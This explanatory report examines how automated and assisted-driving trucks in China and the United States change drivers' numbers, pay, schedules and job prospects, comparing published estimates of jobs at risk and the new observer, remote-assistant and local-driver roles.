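On some Chinese routes, one awake driver with Level 2 assistance has already replaced a pair. IDTechEx's *Assisted Driving Systems Are Powering a Million km a Day in China* (2025) gives two examples from Inceptio, the developer whose system Shuangying Li used on his trip to Jinan. On the 800 km route between Nanchang and Shanghai, the number of drivers per truck fell from two to one. On the 1,300 km route from Guangzhou to Luohe, Inceptio set up a relay with a transfer hub in Wuhan, and the number of drivers fell from six to four.

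IDTechEx is a market research firm that visited Inceptio, which has an interest in these figures. The article also states that one truck and one driver now do the work that two trucks and four drivers used to do between Nanchang and Shanghai. That would cut the number of drivers by 75%, but the article puts the saving in labour costs at about 50%, which fits a cut from two drivers to one. The Guangzhou figure combines the effects of automation and a hub, which would let drivers work shorter stretches even in ordinary trucks.

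Zhijia, a rival developer, makes a similar claim. *Look mom, no hands! Zhijia Tech driving driverless logistics* (Cang, Peng and Zheng, 2024) reports that the company's system lets one trucker cover 800 km a day, a distance for which hauliers previously needed two truckers.

These ratios would not apply in the United States, where a lone driver could legally cover the 800 km in one shift without any automation. Most American hauliers would not have employed the driver whom the Chinese hauliers no longer need on that route.

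### Who gets the second driver's pay?

Deshun, a refrigerated haulier in Shandong with more than 100 trucks, has tried Inceptio's system on three of them. Its chief executive says in inforMARE's *Self-driving systems provide benefits to trucking companies and drivers* (2024) that one driver now covers 1,000 km trips that used to need two, and that the yearly cost of running each truck has almost halved. Ding, one of the company's fleet managers, says that two drivers used to split the 3,000 yuan paid for a 600 km round trip, for example, and that one driver now gets it all.

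If Ding is right, the second driver's wage goes to the remaining driver, and the haulier's wage bill for that trip does not fall. The 50% saving that IDTechEx reports would require the haulier to keep that wage and pay the remaining driver no more than before.

The driver's pay per trip doubles, but her pay per hour of work stays the same. At 80 km/h, the round trip takes 7.5 hours. When two people shared the driving equally, each spent 3.75 hours at the wheel for 1,500 yuan, or 400 yuan an hour. One driver who watches the road for all 7.5 hours and receives 3,000 yuan also earns 400 yuan an hour, but she no longer spends half the trip as a passenger.

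inforMARE, an Italian transport journal, doubts that the higher pay will last. It expects drivers to go back to 1,500 yuan once more hauliers have the system. They would then earn 200 yuan for each hour at the wheel, half the old rate. This is a forecast, but it fits a business in which hauliers compete mainly on price.

Drivers' own accounts are scarce. Ding says the system reduces fatigue and lets people drive further each day and earn more, but he manages trucks for one of Inceptio's customers. Someone who has spent 13 hours alone in a cab, as Li did, might not see the longer distance as a benefit. No one appears to have independently surveyed Chinese drivers on these routes about fatigue, loneliness or the length of their days.

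The American evidence is thin too. All five truck drivers interviewed for a 2022 analysis of automated freight disliked the lane assistance and automatic braking they had used. They also described going weeks without direct contact with their employers. But a former test driver for Peloton, a company that linked trucks electronically, told Viscelli that following another truck was less monotonous than driving alone because he was constantly talking to the driver ahead.

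Many drivers find it hard to sleep while someone else drives, so some would not miss having a partner. But a partner can take over driving when the driver is ill or drowsy, which a Level 2 system cannot do.

### A working day of sixteen hours

Unlike the driver on the imaginary overnight run, many long-haul drivers have no regular bedtime, because they take whatever load comes next.

In 2018 Viscelli worked through what sleeping on call would mean for drivers. A typical load of general freight travels about 500 miles. The truck would drive itself for 450 of those miles, which takes about nine hours. The driver would then spend six to eight hours delivering the load, waiting, and collecting another. After that, the truck would return to the motorway and the driver would go back to bed.

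A driver who worked seven hours and then spent nine in the bunk would be on a 16-hour cycle. If she first went to bed at 22:00, her next bedtimes would be 14:00, 06:00 and 22:00, so only one sleep in three would fall at night. She would complete 10.5 cycles a week and work 73.5 hours, although federal rules are meant to limit her to 60.

The rules would therefore have to change, or drivers would have to break them. Viscelli reports that many long-haul drivers already work 80 hours a week or more, partly by leaving waiting and other unpaid work out of their logs. The closest schedule he has seen to the on-call one is that of drivers who train newcomers. They sleep while the trainee drives on the motorway and get up for junctions, towns and loading docks, where an automated truck would also need help. Trainers often work more than 100 hours a week and suffer extreme fatigue.

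The comparison probably overstates the danger, since a trainer also has to teach and may not trust the trainee enough to sleep. But an automated truck does not need to stop for the night, and Viscelli expects competition to make the fastest schedule normal. He sees a better case for sleeping on call in specialised work, such as hauling vehicles or heavy equipment, where pay is higher and drivers are not hurrying to the next load.

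### Pay for miles the truck drives itself

When the truck does most of the driving, pay by the mile becomes hard to justify and hard to live on. At the 2025 American average of about 82 cents a mile, a driver earns about $409 for a 500-mile load.

| How the haulier pays the on-call driver | Pay for the load |
|---|---|
| 82 cents for all 500 miles | $409 |
| 55 cents for all 500 miles | $273 |
| 82 cents for the 50 miles she drives | $41 |

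The second rate would keep her yearly pay the same if the truck covered 50% more miles, but she would handle 50% more loads and spend no less time away from home. The third rate would pay her $5 to $7 for each of her six to eight hours of work, less than the federal minimum wage even if her sleeping hours did not count as work.

Paying by the hour would avoid this, but the haulier would then have to pay for waiting at loading docks, which many truckload drivers now do unpaid. That would give the haulier a reason to shorten the wait. Without hourly pay, the driver would spend a larger share of her working time on the tasks that pay least, because the truck would have taken over the paid driving.

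### How many jobs would an empty cab remove?

According to early reports, automated driving put millions of American jobs at risk. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, give three reasons such figures are too high: people misread the federal job categories and so count too many truck drivers, drivers do more than drive, and only some kinds of trucking suit automation. Long-distance work is the easiest to automate, but most drivers work locally.

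Later estimates are lower but still far apart.

| Estimate | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viscelli, 2018 | Divides large carriers' revenue by revenue per driver | 294,000 jobs at risk |
| Gittleman and Monaco, 2020 | Uses a 2002 vehicle survey to find the share of long-distance work | At most about 400,000 jobs |
| Department of Transportation, 2021 | Applies long-distance shares to federal job counts | About 528,000 drivers at risk |
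| Shipment analysis, 2022 | Adds up the hours drivers need on fast roads | 10% to 94% of long-haul hours |

Viscelli counted only jobs at large carriers whose drivers make long motorway trips and do little besides driving, because these carriers could best afford the technology. For general freight in ordinary trailers, he divided $30.5 billion of revenue by $174,000 per driver, which gives about 175,000 jobs. Refrigerated freight added 36,000. He also included an estimated 83,000 drivers who move parcels and small shipments between depots, based partly on the assumption that 40% of drivers at small-shipment carriers do this work.

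The government study, *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (Waschik, Taylor and Friedman, 2021), was mainly about the wider economy. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a presentation of the research at the National Bureau of Economic Research, sets out the study's assumption that about 52% of heavy-truck drivers at haulage companies (roughly 454,000) and 8% of those at other businesses (roughly 75,000) drive long distances.

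The model assumes that at most 81.4% of long-distance trucking can be automated, because border crossings, hazardous loads and very valuable goods would still need people. After ten years, automated trucks make up 75% of new purchases if adoption is fast and 19% if it is slow.

Total American employment rises by an average of 26,400 to 35,100 jobs in the model, or about 0.02% of the workforce, because cheaper freight helps other businesses. Average earnings also rise by $203 to $267 a year per worker, which is small compared with the $46,230 a driver would stop earning if they lost their job. In a California version published by SVLG (2021), a Silicon Valley business group, fast adoption adds about 2,400 jobs in the state.

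According to the 2025 presentation, the research was already five or six years old and some of its data were older. No newer national estimate appears to have replaced it.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap comes from which miles a truck can drive by itself. The 2022 analysis covered nearly 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles from a federal survey. The researchers mapped the routes, separated roads where traffic averaged at least 50 mph from slower ones, and calculated the hours a driver would need, including ten-hour breaks.

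If automated trucks worked only in the southern states where companies were testing them, they would affect 10% of those hours. Using them nationwide in spring and summer would raise the share to more than half. Automating every trip over 500 miles in all seasons would add 33 percentage points, and automating all motorway driving would bring the total to 94%. Depending on how many long-haul drivers there are, that means from 30,000 to more than 500,000 affected jobs.

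Automating most driving hours would not necessarily eliminate as many jobs, however, because drivers also do other work. Viscelli notes that driving may take only about half of the working time in many of the jobs most at risk. If so, a truck that took over 94% of the driving would remove about 47% of the work, and somebody would still have to do the rest.

The estimates also treat growth in local work differently. Freight would have to grow to 4.7 times its present volume (18.75 ÷ 4) to keep total hours of work the same on the 1,500 km trip, and to 2.5 times on an 800 km trip. American trucks already carry about 70% of the country's freight by weight, so even taking everything from trains, ships and pipelines would increase their load by only about 43%.

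The 2022 analysis similarly found that a 50% rise in demand for trucking would offset only about five of the 94 percentage points. Viscelli thinks new driving jobs could outnumber those lost, but he counts home delivery jobs, which online shopping would increase with or without automated trucks. The government model leaves out the growth in local deliveries.

Lay-offs also depend on how quickly drivers leave anyway. The government study assumes that 10.5% leave the occupation each year. If hauliers stopped hiring, the workforce would halve in just over six years without lay-offs (0.895^6.25 ≈ 0.5). In the model, lay-offs therefore happen only when adoption is fast, taking five years, and they reach at most 11,000 in a year.

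That average combines employers with very different rates. At large truckload carriers, annual turnover was 95% in late 2017, although many of those drivers moved to another haulier. At carriers of small shipments, it was 7%. Even if everyone in that 7% left trucking, these carriers' workforce would take nearly ten years to halve. The drivers with the best jobs are the least likely to leave before automation reaches them, though they are older than average and many will retire.

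### Recruiting for a job that may disappear

All four estimates cover trucks that drive the motorway stretch with nobody aboard, so they leave out second drivers who lose their places on trucks that keep the first driver.

Those places matter for training as well as employment. American hauliers often pair a trainee with an experienced driver, or put two trainees in one truck, as CRST did. If an automated system replaced one of the two, a job would be lost, along with the chance for a newcomer to learn in it.

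Automation could also affect driving jobs that are hard to automate. Viscelli found that the carriers most likely to automate also train most new drivers, who later move to better jobs elsewhere. At one large truckload carrier, 90% of new drivers had little or no experience. A timber haulier or tanker operator that relies on such carriers for experienced recruits might run short of them even if it never automated its own trucks.

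A long delay makes this harder to manage. With 10.5% of 528,000 drivers leaving each year, hauliers need about 55,000 replacements a year to keep the same number of drivers. If talk of driverless trucks halved recruitment while automation reduced the need for drivers by only 2% a year, hauliers would be short of about 17,000 drivers after the first year. They might raise wages to attract more, so a long middle stage could benefit drivers who stayed.

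It is unclear whether forecasts of automation are putting people off trucking, and no study appears to have measured their effect on recruitment. Many newcomers may not look that far ahead. At the carrier Viscelli describes, half of new drivers left within about 27 weeks, and many others left soon after a year, when the company forgave their training debt. Someone who expects to stay for 30 years has more reason to worry about driverless trucks.

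The American Trucking Associations, which represents hauliers, has favoured the idea of a driver who rests while the truck drives itself. Viscelli points out that one advantage for its members is that this idea may not scare recruits away. Whether the job was expected to last five years or 30 would matter a great deal to a young driver.

### Observers, remote assistants and local drivers

Safety observers have the first new jobs that automated trucks create, and probably the shortest-lived, since success ends the job.

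Remote assistants' jobs could last longer, but there would be few of them. If 200 driverless trucks do the work of 300 lone drivers, and one assistant can look after 20 trucks, the control room needs ten people at any moment. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who each work 40 hours takes 4.2 people per desk, or 42 in total. With the 64 local drivers, 106 people would do work that once employed 300, not counting mechanics and hub staff.

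Remote driving could be a better job than long-haul trucking in some ways. Viscelli expects people would work shifts near home, would be less likely to wait unpaid, and would probably be employees, since companies would have to invest heavily in control rooms. The work might attract women and younger people who don't want to live in a truck. But having more people willing to do the job would push wages down, and hauliers would no longer have to pay extra for weeks away from home.

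He is most optimistic about convoys in which one driver leads several driverless trucks, as KargoBot's "captains" do. The lead driver would be responsible for more freight and need more skill, and her wage would be a small part of the total cost. He expects convoys to lead to fewer but better long-haul jobs.

He is least optimistic about local work. In the figures he collected, long-haul truckload drivers earned about $47,000 to $54,000 a year, while port drivers earned $29,000 as contractors or $35,000 as employees. Drivers who carry trailers to and from motorway hubs could end up like port drivers, with similar pay, long unpaid waits and their own trucks to finance. Pay for a driver who moves small shipments between depots would fall further, from $69,000 to about $36,000, if she took an ordinary delivery job. If she took a local job with her existing employer, she might lose only $9,600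 a year.

### What each side says about job quality

Developers say automation will remove the part of the job people dislike and create local work that lets drivers sleep at home. They also argue that hauliers cannot find enough drivers. Zhijia's chief executive talks of freeing people from "repetitive and low-value physical labor", according to Cang and colleagues. High turnover is evidence that many long-haul jobs are bad, but not that the new jobs will be better.

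Viscelli also disputes that there is a simple shortage of drivers. More than ten million Americans hold a commercial driving licence, and about three million trucks require one. Several million licence holders have probably tried long-haul trucking and left, which suggests that hauliers lack people willing to accept their terms.

The five drivers interviewed for the 2022 analysis were not attracted to local work. Nearly all expected shorter trips to mean more unpaid waiting and less money, and one did not want to move to a city. About 40% of older truckers come from rural areas, far from many of the hubs where the new jobs would be. Five drivers are too few to represent the occupation, but developers could answer their specific objections by publishing the pay and hours of local drivers they employ.

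The unions' best evidence that existing jobs are worth protecting comes from parcel and small-shipment carriers, where union membership is high, pay is better and drivers stay for years. Viscelli expects these drivers to have more say in how carriers introduce automation. But some union contracts excuse drivers from loading and repairs, which leaves them with little except motorway driving, the easiest task to automate.

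Owner-operators have the most to gain from sleeping on call, because they would keep the extra income themselves. The government study assumed that the technology would initially cost $100,000 per truck. Spread over a nine-year working life, that is about $11,100 a year. If an owner drives 86,000 miles a year and the system adds 50% to that, it would cost her 26 cents for each extra mile, before interest and repairs. Her advantage would last only until enough other trucks ran through the night to push freight rates down.
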